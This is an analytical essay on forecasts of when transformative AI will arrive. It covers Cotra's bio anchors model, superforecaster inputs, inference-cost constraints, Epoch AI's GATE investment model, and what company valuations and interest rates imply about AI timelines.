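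A government could fund a very large training run without waiting for spending to rise gradually. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that an American project with the peak GDP share of the Manhattan or Apollo programme could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, assuming ample money and political support. Whether that run would reach the short-horizon median depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If they had halved the compute required every three years since 2020, the run would be equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, a hundredth of the median. If they had improved threefold a year with no limit on the total gain, it would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP, which exceeds the median.

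### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Three questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs, then put those answers into the model.

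| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years in her text, 2.5 in Hadshar's comparison | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2020, raised to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022 (both for 2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

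With the superforecasters' answers, the probability that training would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. With their most aggressive answers, the date was about 2065, and with their most conservative, it was after 2100.

Hadshar named the doubling time of spending as the biggest single cause of the difference. A simplified version of the model can be used to estimate roughly how many years of the difference each cause explains. This version uses only the medium-horizon anchor, and spending stops growing abruptly at the cap. Algorithms improve from 2025 until the total gain reaches a thousandfold, and for Cotra this improvement halves the compute needed for training every three years.

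| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Year in which training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Spending | 2065 |
| Hardware prices | 2053 |
| Algorithms | 2043 |
| All three | 2080 |

The lower spending alone adds 17 years, the slower fall in hardware prices alone adds 5, and the faster algorithms alone remove 5. Together they add 32 years, because a project whose budget hardly grows has to wait for cheaper chips, and the slower fall in prices then adds 15 years instead of 5. Spending accounts for 17 to 30 years of the delay, depending on the order in which one changes the inputs. The low starting figure of $35 million would add less than two years if spending then doubled every two years, so most of the delay from spending comes from combining the low start with slow growth.

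Faster algorithms help so little because they soon reach the limit on their total gain. This also fits Hadshar's finding that lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years barely changed the model's output.

Many superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Some teams wrote that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years and that Meta and Google were cutting budgets. One team cited Carey's 2018 calculation as a reason to expect almost no growth for decades, though it had correctly shown only that one trend could not continue.

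GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023, which already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Their forecast path put the cost of the largest run at about $300 million in 2050, but OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the discussion of John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Against that estimate, Cotra's $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the superforecasters' $35 million was too low by a factor of 11.

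The date of 2090 came from Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, which also gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, which defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, the superforecasters' own median probability by 2070 was 3.75%. The superforecasters' main disagreement with Cotra was therefore about something other than the three questions.

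### The retrospective of 2026

When Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to him. Using Epoch AI measurements that Crox had collected, he compared actual yearly growth with what Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected. Effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

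| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's inputs after 2025 | Expected, according to Alexander | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | close to the measured rate | about 2.5 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | close to the measured rate | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical compute | 1.9 | about 2.8 (implied by his totals) | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

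Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the error is measured using logarithms. On Alexander's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, and spending, chip prices and the length of training runs account for the rest. He was impressed that Cotra had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. One of his readers admitted having wrongly doubted in 2020 that debt investors would ever fund AI on such a scale.

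Cotra's spending forecast looks worse if one uses the growth she assumed for the years after 2025. She assumed that spending would double every two years, which is 1.4-fold growth a year, while the measured growth was 2.5-fold. Spending then explains more than a third of the error. This is somewhat unfair to her, because she expected fast growth up to 2025 and slower growth only afterwards, but recent estimates of the growth in training costs are all still well above 1.4-fold a year. Crox thought the faster pace could last until about 2030. By then each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, and he considered spending on that scale unlikely unless AI seemed very close to doing all human work.

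Alexander thought that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Crox's results only partly support this. He used Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It originally put the automation of the whole economy at around 2040. Updating it for faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date only to late 2034. To reach late 2028, Crox also had to cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, on the grounds that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research. The correction would also have had a limited effect in Cotra's own model, because the medium-horizon anchor allows at most a thousandfold gain from algorithmic progress, and threefold progress a year would reach that limit in little more than six years.

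*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) also places the main error in the requirement. The post argues that averaging several anchors cannot help if none of them has much to do with how AI works, and gives the evolution anchor as an example, since over 90% of its computation took place in nematode worms. It also credits much recent progress to models that do more computation while answering, which Cotra's model left out. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, had objected earlier that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as the price halving time as fixed numbers, an objection that also applies to the spending path.

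*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic progress has raised training efficiency at a steady exponential rate. The post attributes part of the improvement to one-off optimisations, each of which can raise efficiency only so far, and part to better data, including material that companies obtain from human experts. Expert data costs money, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress may be the result of spending.

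Research on algorithms costs money too. To reproduce threefold algorithmic progress a year in Davidson's model, Crox had research inputs (researchers and compute) grow 2.4-fold a year, with each doubling of inputs yielding 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If a shortage of money held input growth to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would improve only about 1.7-fold a year. In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same rate however little anyone spends, so budget cuts delay transformative AI less than they would if they also slowed research.

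## 2023: a forecast in which AI must be cheap to run as well as possible to build

Cotra's model estimates when a developer will be able to pay for the training run, but it leaves out the cost of inference, which means running the finished model for its users. A system that does an ordinary job for $1,000 an hour will replace few workers. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a low running cost a condition for transformative AGI and put its probability by 2043 at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised semiconductor companies.

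Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their forecast in an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, including inference, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. This limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less. They also required the systems to be in large-scale use by 2043.

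Under this definition, an AI as intelligent as a human that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it needed outsized computing resources. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought such a system might well exist by 2043. Their 0.4% estimate is the product of ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
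| AI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause a long delay | 70% |
| Early AGIs do not cause or advise a delay | 90% |
| War does not cause a long delay | 70% |
| Pandemics do not cause a long delay | 90% |
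| Economic depression does not cause a long delay | 95% |

### How the $25 limit gets 16%

Like Cotra, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, but they thought it did far more computation than her estimate of 10^15 operations per second. Researchers had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single biological one. Cotra had also counted computation only when a neuron fires, about once a second, although a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and so must compute whether to fire that often. Correcting for both raised the estimate to between 10^20 and 10^21 operations per second.

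In 2023, Nvidia's H100 chip could do about 10^15 useful operations per second, and the forecast assumed that a large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would take 100,000 to a million of these chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost had to fall about 100,000-fold to come in under $25 an hour and leave money for training and robots.

They did not expect chips to provide much of that. Nvidia's chips were improving by about 27% a year in operations per dollar, or 38-fold over 15 years, and the last five years before 2043 would go to manufacturing. Electricity was an even harder limit, because a million H100s would use about $100,000 of it an hour. AGI would therefore be cheap only if it needed far less computation than the brain does. They had no good evidence on whether it would, so they gave equal probability to ten values for the computation required,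 from 10^16 to 10^25 operations per second.

| Operations per second needed | Hourly cost on 2023 chips | Chip improvement that brings it below $25 | Probability of that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | $25 or less | 10-fold | 98% |
| 10^17 | $250 | 100-fold | 48% |
| 10^18 | $2,500 | 1,000-fold | 8% |
| 10^19 | $25,000 | 10,000-fold | 2% |
| 10^20 to 10^25 (six values) | $250,000 or more | over 10,000-fold | about 0% |

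The ten values average 15.6%, which they rounded to 16%. This counts a cost of exactly $25 as a failure. Counting it as a success would give about 26%, so the table's coarse steps matter a good deal. Raising the limit to $250 would also give about 26%, and each further tenfold increase adds another ten percentage points.

The estimate of how much computation the brain does matters much more. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16 operations per second, which ten H100s could supply for $25 an hour in 2023. With her figure, the probability of this step would be 98%. If chips' performance per dollar instead grew by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI now reports, it would improve almost 400-fold in 15 years, but the probability would rise only to 30%.

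### How chips and power get 46%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then asked whether industry could make enough hardware for AI to do a tenth of the world's commercial work, about a trillion hours a year. They measured the hardware in wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, and assumed 50 AI chips per wafer. Their estimates of how many wafers this would take ran from under 100,000 to over a billion. In 2022 the world was making about two million wafers a year with the most advanced process. Nvidia used roughly 20,000 wafers a year, some from an older process.

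They treated seven levels of need as equally likely and guessed the chance of meeting each one. If 10 million wafers were needed, for example, they gave a 50% chance of making enough chips and a 67% chance of building the 100 gigawatts of power stations to run them, or 34% for both. If 100 million were needed, the chance of both was 3%. The average over the seven levels was 46%.

They doubted the higher levels partly because of the cost. A hundred gigawatts of power stations could cost $1 trillion, more than any private investment ever made. They thought a single company would find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion to $1 trillion for a speculative venture, and they could hardly think of a start-up that had expanded an input so abruptly. Investors usually prefer to fund gradual growth and check the results along the way. If it took a dozen years of progress to convince investors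 that AGI would pay, builders would have less than a decade left before 2043. An investment can have a positive net present value and still start too late because investors didn't recognize its value in time.

The data centres cost more than the power stations. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so 100 gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion.

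Money would not remove construction delays either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an order for 100,000 AI chips takes months to years, because Nvidia must first contract for more capacity at its manufacturer, TSMC. An order for 10 million chips requires new factories, which take three to five years to build. They pointed to the car industry, which cancelled chip orders in 2020 and could not get enough chips when demand returned. Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021, yet the chip industry could not meet their demand within three years.

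### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%. The method is still valid if each probability fully accounts for the success of the earlier steps. They believed that theirs did, but the probabilities for the two economic steps do not quite do so.

The $25 limit includes the cost of training, so it also limits how much hardware each hour of AI labour can use. A billion wafers would hold 50 billion chips. At $2.50 an hour each, running continuously, these chips would cost about $1,100 for each of the trillion hours of work. With a hundred million wafers, each hour of work would cost $110. If inference and training together cost less than $25 an hour, the three highest levels of need are impossible, and excluding them raises the average from 46% to 79%.

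A similar problem affects the 16%. The algorithms step assumes that researchers have found a method that works, which they can hardly do if they cannot afford to try it. If a method needs 10^23 operations per second and, like a person, 30 years of waking experience, one training run would cost over $400 billion even on chips 100 times better than the H100. Dropping 10^23 and the two values above it raises the 16% to 22%. Both corrections together raise the overall probability from 0.4% to about 1%, so the dependence between these steps explains little of the gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate and the judges' estimates.

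### Whether a partly capable system would pay for the next one

The argument about investors assumes that AGI remains a speculative venture until it arrives. By contrast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain in the same paper that each generation of silicon transistors earned revenue that paid for the next, which is why no rival technology has caught up. They did not apply this reasoning to AI models, although a developer can also use revenue from each model to finance its successor.

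Later figures support the transistor pattern. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called Nvidia's data centre revenue growth of about 50% a year "blistering". By late 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both companies sell systems that fall well short of the $25 definition, and each earns millions of dollars in annual revenue per employee. Investors can therefore check results long before anyone builds transformative AGI, though revenue on that scale does not prove that sales will cover the next round of spending.

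Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected that researchers building the next system would have to bid for chips and electricity against partly capable AI products that were already profitable. A developer that sells such products has more money but must decide how much of its hardware to divert from paying customers.

The number of AI workers may be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in the 2023 forecast. A tenth of the world's commercial work equals the work of about 500 million full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Those agents are not equivalent to human workers, so the figure is better evidence of the supply of hardware than of how much work they could do.

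### How much depends on the definition

Without the two economic steps, the other eight multiply to 5.4%. Removing the step about robots as well raises the result to 9%, close to the lower end of the judges' range. Requirements about cost, quantity and physical labour therefore account for more than half of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4% and the judges' highest figure of 45%.

Those requirements make sense for forecasting when AI will replace most workers, but less so for forecasting its effect on science or on AI research, where an hour of work can be worth far more than $25. Anthropic's revenue of roughly $14 million per employee, which Epoch AI reported in May 2026, works out to about $7,000 per working hour. That overstates what one more worker would add, since the revenue also has to pay for compute, but a company like this could profitably use an AI system that did a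 researcher's work for hundreds of dollars an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected readers to object that the first expensive AGIs would solve the remaining problems and make themselves cheap. They replied that these systems would probably arrive late in the period, leaving little time to build new factories and power stations, and that even superhuman engineers would not immediately solve problems that thousands of clever people had worked on for decades. This is a good reply about factories, but a weaker one about the amount of computation a system needs, because developers can reduce that by changing software alone.

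### The falling price of a fixed capability

Since 2023 the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to improve. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this is six times the pace at which computing became cheaper and four times the pace for DNA sequencing.

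The cost of reaching some scores has fallen even faster. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. OpenAI's o3 model could reach it for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004.

At 13-fold a year, a 100,000-fold fall in cost takes 4.5 years. At the 27% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured for chips, it takes 48 years. But the faster rate applies only to things that AI can already do. It is measured from when some model first reaches a given score, usually at a high price, so it cannot show when a model will first be able to do nearly all human work.

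If the first AGI cost $250,000 an hour, a 13-fold yearly decline would bring it to $25 in 3.6 years. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (Erol et al., 2025) found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. At those rates, the same drop would take 2.9 or 7.9 years. The slower rate may be the better guide, because exams and games are easier to optimise for than a whole job. A delay of three to eight years would be enough to miss a 2043 deadline if the first AGI appeared in 2040, but it is short compared with the uncertainty about when that AGI will appear.

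### The hourly cost of AI agents

Developers can also spend more on inference to get better results, so the newest capabilities might be getting less affordable while old ones get cheaper. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examined this with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working hours, of tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task of that length by the number of human hours.

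Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as more money is spent running it. At each model's most economical point, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3's cost reached $350 an hour. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that he had data on few models, had not plotted cost against release date, and was using prices for the OpenAI models that might be several times too high.

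Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view, arguing that a higher cost per task doesn't show that AI is becoming less competitive with human workers, because longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. In a comment there, a reader suggests checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons.

METR's task records support Redwood's side. Successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a human would cost, and this share has not risen with newer models. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's figure is much higher because he divided the spending limit per task, which has to cover a few successes on much longer tasks, by the shorter time horizon. The 3% is probably somewhat too low, since agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. But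 time horizons have also doubled about every three months with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

These results also bear on the 16%. A dollar an hour bought about 4 × 10^14 operations per second on 2023 chips, less than a twentieth of the 10^16 at the bottom of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. Programming tasks of an hour or two evidently require far less computation than they estimate the brain performs. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and other kinds of work might require as much as their estimate.

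Whether AI is cheaper than people also depends on the scale of the work. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, human experts need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. In mid-2026 the best agents gave better value than people only for the first few thousand dollars of spending, after which their progress stalled. Most of the money spent on the agents went to running experiments, a cost that remains even if the AI's labour is nearly free.

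### When automation does not repay its fixed cost

An hourly price leaves out what an employer must pay upfront. Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT measured this cost for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). For each visual task, they estimated how accurate a system would have to be, what it would cost to build and maintain, and how much a firm would save in wages. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages American firms spent on visual tasks AI could technically do.

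Their example was a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients is about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera that did it perfectly would save the bakery roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of developing and running the system. A vendor that sold the same system to a thousand such bakeries could save them a total of $14 million a year and spread the development cost across them. Svanberg and colleagues therefore found that automation would spread faster if firms could buy it as a service.

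General-purpose models work much the same way, because the developer pays for training once and rents the model to everyone. The bakery still has to install the camera, connect it to the model and deal with mistakes. Neither Roodman's price per benchmark score nor Ord's price per hour includes those costs.

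## 2025: how much investment the expected return would justify, and why investors spent less

One bakery cannot justify the cost of automating a few hours of work, but employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labour. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a model to estimate how much it would be worth spending now to automate that labour sooner. With the default settings, the estimate was about a fifth of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, starting immediately. According to the paper, companies spent roughly $200 billion on compute in 2024.

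### How GATE turns investment into output

GATE has a single imaginary planner and no companies, lenders or investors. The planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI hardware, and research into better hardware and software. A computer searches for the plan that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, with future benefits discounted at 5% a year. Epoch AI describes the core of the model as a feedback loop in which investment pays for compute, compute makes automation possible, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is invested again.

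A dollar of hardware provides H operations a year. At the start H is 10^18, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip provides for its price. Software efficiency, S, starts at 1 and rises with algorithmic progress, so a dollar buys H × S of effective compute. Research raises both. For hardware,

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ ÷ H^φ,

where R is yearly research spending and θ, λ and φ are constants. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Dividing by H^φ makes further gains harder as hardware improves. Software follows the same rule with different constants, but better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new purchases.

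The planner uses some of the compute for training and the rest for inference. Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward because a model can do harder tasks if it computes for longer. Automation starts to spread when C reaches a level C0 and is complete at C1. In between, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × log(C/C0) ÷ log(C1/C0),

where f0 is the share at the start. If C1 is 100,000 times C0, each tenfold increase in C automates another fifth of the tasks that only people could do at first. The compute for inference runs "digital workers". The number of them on a task is the compute the planner gives to that task divided by the compute that matches one human worker.

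World output, with the default settings, is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is ordinary capital, A is a constant and W combines the work that people and AI do on every task. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Partial automation still has a large effect. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and the people it replaced stayed idle, output would double without any new factories. If those people moved to the remaining tasks, it would triple.

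### The price of building quickly

GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. Let V be the cost of the world's existing AI hardware at normal prices, and let x be the amount of new hardware bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, the new hardware costs

(V/8) × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1).

| New hardware in one year, relative to the existing stock | Total cost, as a multiple of V | Average price, as a multiple of the normal price |
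|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 200% | 78 | 39 |

Epoch AI chose such steep costs because advanced chips depend on specialised suppliers and a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

Hardware in the model also wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year, so half of it is gone after 2.3 years. Keeping the stock constant therefore costs 69% of V every year. Early spending still has a lasting effect in the model, because the compute used for training accumulates and, like the results of research, never wears out. This weakens the case for postponing chip purchases until AI can do more work.

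The physical limits barely affect investment in 2025. If the world owns Q of compute, it can use Q ÷ (1 + Q/L), where L is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, an estimate based on how much heat the Earth can shed. GATE starts with about 10^28 operations a year for running AI, ten orders of magnitude below L. Hardware efficiency is also capped, but at 100,000 times its starting level.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is 125 times the $200 billion spent in 2024, but if it all went on hardware, it would buy only about five times as much. The planner would still invest this much because AI would take over much of the work that now earns people $50 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, $50 trillion in 14 years is worth $25 trillion today, so one year of spending at this level would pay for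 itself if it brought full automation forward by a year, provided that full automation was no more than 14 years away.

Epoch AI called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. The default run predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho also thought extremely unlikely. They still took the model as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI.

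### Competing explanations of the gap

The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). GATE's investment figure is 66 times as large.

Investors may doubt the technology. In GATE's standard version, investment is planned on the assumption that enough compute will certainly automate everything. Potlogea and Ho instead based the plan on a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and on research being a tenth as productive as it really is in the model. Together, these changes cut the initial investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion.

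Potlogea and Ho used the tenfold reduction to represent investors capturing only a small share of the benefit. On its own, the reduction barely changed the planner's investment in 2025. But this is a weak test, because the reduction applies only to research, and the planner still receives the full benefit of every chip and trained model.

A rough calculation suggests that the captured share matters much more than that. Suppose the whole $25 trillion goes on hardware, and each extra chip is worth the same however many there are. Under GATE's cost formula, a builder would spend only $380 billion if it expected to receive about 4% of the benefit the planner counts. At 2.2%, the average Nordhaus found for American innovators, it would spend about $150 billion. A builder that expected a 10% share and a 40% chance of success would also expect to receive 4%, so we can't tell from the size of the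 gap whether investors spent less because they doubted AI would succeed or because they expected to capture little of the benefit.

Investors may also have spent less because building faster costs more. GATE includes this extra cost, but its formula lets the planner buy any amount of hardware in any year at a high enough price. Some of the $25 trillion therefore depends on assuming that more money always speeds up construction, even though new chip factories take years to build.

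GATE also has no financing constraint, because the planner can take a quarter of world output directly, whereas companies would have to persuade savers to give up that much consumption. The model leaves out other things that could discourage investors, including the cost of robots, the supply of training data, future regulation and special taxes on AI profits. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of the gap.

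The explanations do make different predictions, which other data could test.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Investors doubt the technology | Spending rises sharply when new models do things that investors had thought unlikely |
| Builders expect a small captured share | Users gain far more than developers earn, and governments are willing to pay for projects that companies reject |
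| Rushing costs too much | Chip prices rise steeply with orders, and buyers have money they cannot usefully spend |
| Builders cannot raise the money | Companies with large profits spend far more than equally confident companies that need outside finance |
| GATE exaggerates the benefit | Firms that use a great deal of AI produce little more than before |

Some of this evidence exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The chatbots were worth substantially more to users than developers earned from them, which supports the explanation that investors spent less because developers capture only part of the benefit. In a survey the paper also cites, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity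 or employment in the past three years. That is a reason to doubt GATE's estimate of the benefit, at least for the AI systems those firms were using.

The cost of rushing seems to matter less at the pace companies have actually expanded. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing capacity, has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The five companies' capital expenditure was on course to double in 2026. If rapid expansion had been raising the price of compute as steeply as in GATE, spending would have had to rise much faster than capacity. These figures are weak evidence about what would happen if the companies tried to spend 66 times as much.

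Investment is also linked to companies' beliefs about AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* divided American public companies into those that were positive about AI and all others. Since 2024, the positive companies had accounted for all the growth in capital investment, while investment by the rest had shrunk slightly. But a company with a profitable use for AI has reason both to be optimistic and to invest, so optimism may not be the cause of the higher investment.

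Wachter and Wachter started with actual investment and inferred what companies must believe, which is the reverse of GATE's approach. They argued that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. If the companies build data centres until another one would earn no profit, their investment plans up to 2027 imply that they expect a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Economic growth by 2030 would be 5 to 58 percentage points higher in total, depending on how many such booms follow. Even the actual level of investment may therefore reflect a belief in rapid change. Windfall Trust points out in *Brief #13* that the result depends on assumptions about market power and the probability of a boom. A company that expects to keep most of the gains needs a smaller boom to justify the same spending.

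### What company valuations say about timelines

Asset prices also give evidence of what investors believe. In April 2025, the stock market valued Nvidia at $2.5 trillion, about five weeks of the spending that was optimal in GATE. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them, so an AI that could design chips equally well might destroy its business. Its high value seems to fit a future where AI is in great demand but cannot replace Nvidia's engineers. This inference is shaky, because several years of enormous sales before AI could replace them could justify the same price.

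As a second comparison, investors at that time valued the private companies OpenAI at about $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that planned to sell nothing before superintelligence, at $32 billion. There was no obvious reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely as Anthropic to build AGI, but OpenAI had a much better-known brand and far more users. The gap between their valuations makes sense if investors were mainly betting on ordinary profits from subscriptions and advertising.

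Safe Superintelligence had no such business. If success would bring its shareholders $10 trillion in today's money, a valuation of $32 billion implied a chance of about 0.3%. Investors may have thought success was more likely but expected the company to capture less of the benefit, or to issue many new shares before it succeeded. Like GATE's gap, a low valuation can therefore reflect either doubt about the technology or a small expected share of its value.

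Some people concluded from these prices that investors saw AI as about as important as the search engine, and that AI timelines should therefore be longer. In a recession or a falling stock market, investors would demand profits. Developers would then have to move people and chips from research to products such as automated customer service, and pay for larger data centres out of sales, which would take much longer.

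In April 2025 this shift seemed possible within 12 to 18 months. Instead, capital expenditure kept rising. Wachter and Wachter give a forecast of $755 billion for the five companies in 2026, up from $155 billion in 2022. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that sceptics had criticised for ignoring finance, data centre investment reaches about $500 billion a year by spring 2026. The two figures cover different things, but the scenario's figure no longer looks far too high.

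The argument also assumes that the most advanced AI depends on venture capital. Google, which had taken or shared the lead with its Gemini 2.5 model, could pay for development out of its profits. Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American and Chinese governments might step in rather than lose a race. A financial crash could therefore leave AI development in the hands of fewer, richer organisations. Progress might slow during the reorganisation, but the budget for the largest projects would not necessarily shrink for long.

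### What interest rates say about timelines

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) may be easier to interpret than share prices. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

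Chow and colleagues concluded from low interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which they published later that year, defined the good outcome as economic growth above 30% a year and the bad one as human extinction. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they found that higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth. Surveys of forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. They considered share prices a more ambiguous signal, because faster growth raises future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them.

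The usual formula for the effect of growth, the Ramsey rule, is

r = δ + η × g,

where r is the real interest rate, δ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. GATE sets η at 1.45. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, interest rates would rise by more than 40 percentage points.

Interest rates respond much less to a modest probability. Suppose people have a one in ten chance of being, 20 years from now, either dead or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. A 20-year bond then loses about a tenth of its value, which raises its annual yield by only half a percentage point. If the chance were one in two, the yield would rise by more than three points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider transformative AI nearly certain, but poor evidence that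 they give it less than a 10% chance. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of an AI boom also raises the risk-free interest rate by only about half a point.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to the theory, on the grounds that "economic growth" covers different things. If growth will bring valuable new goods, for example, people may want to save to buy them later. Someone who fears extinction may also keep saving in case humanity survives, since savings are useful only then.

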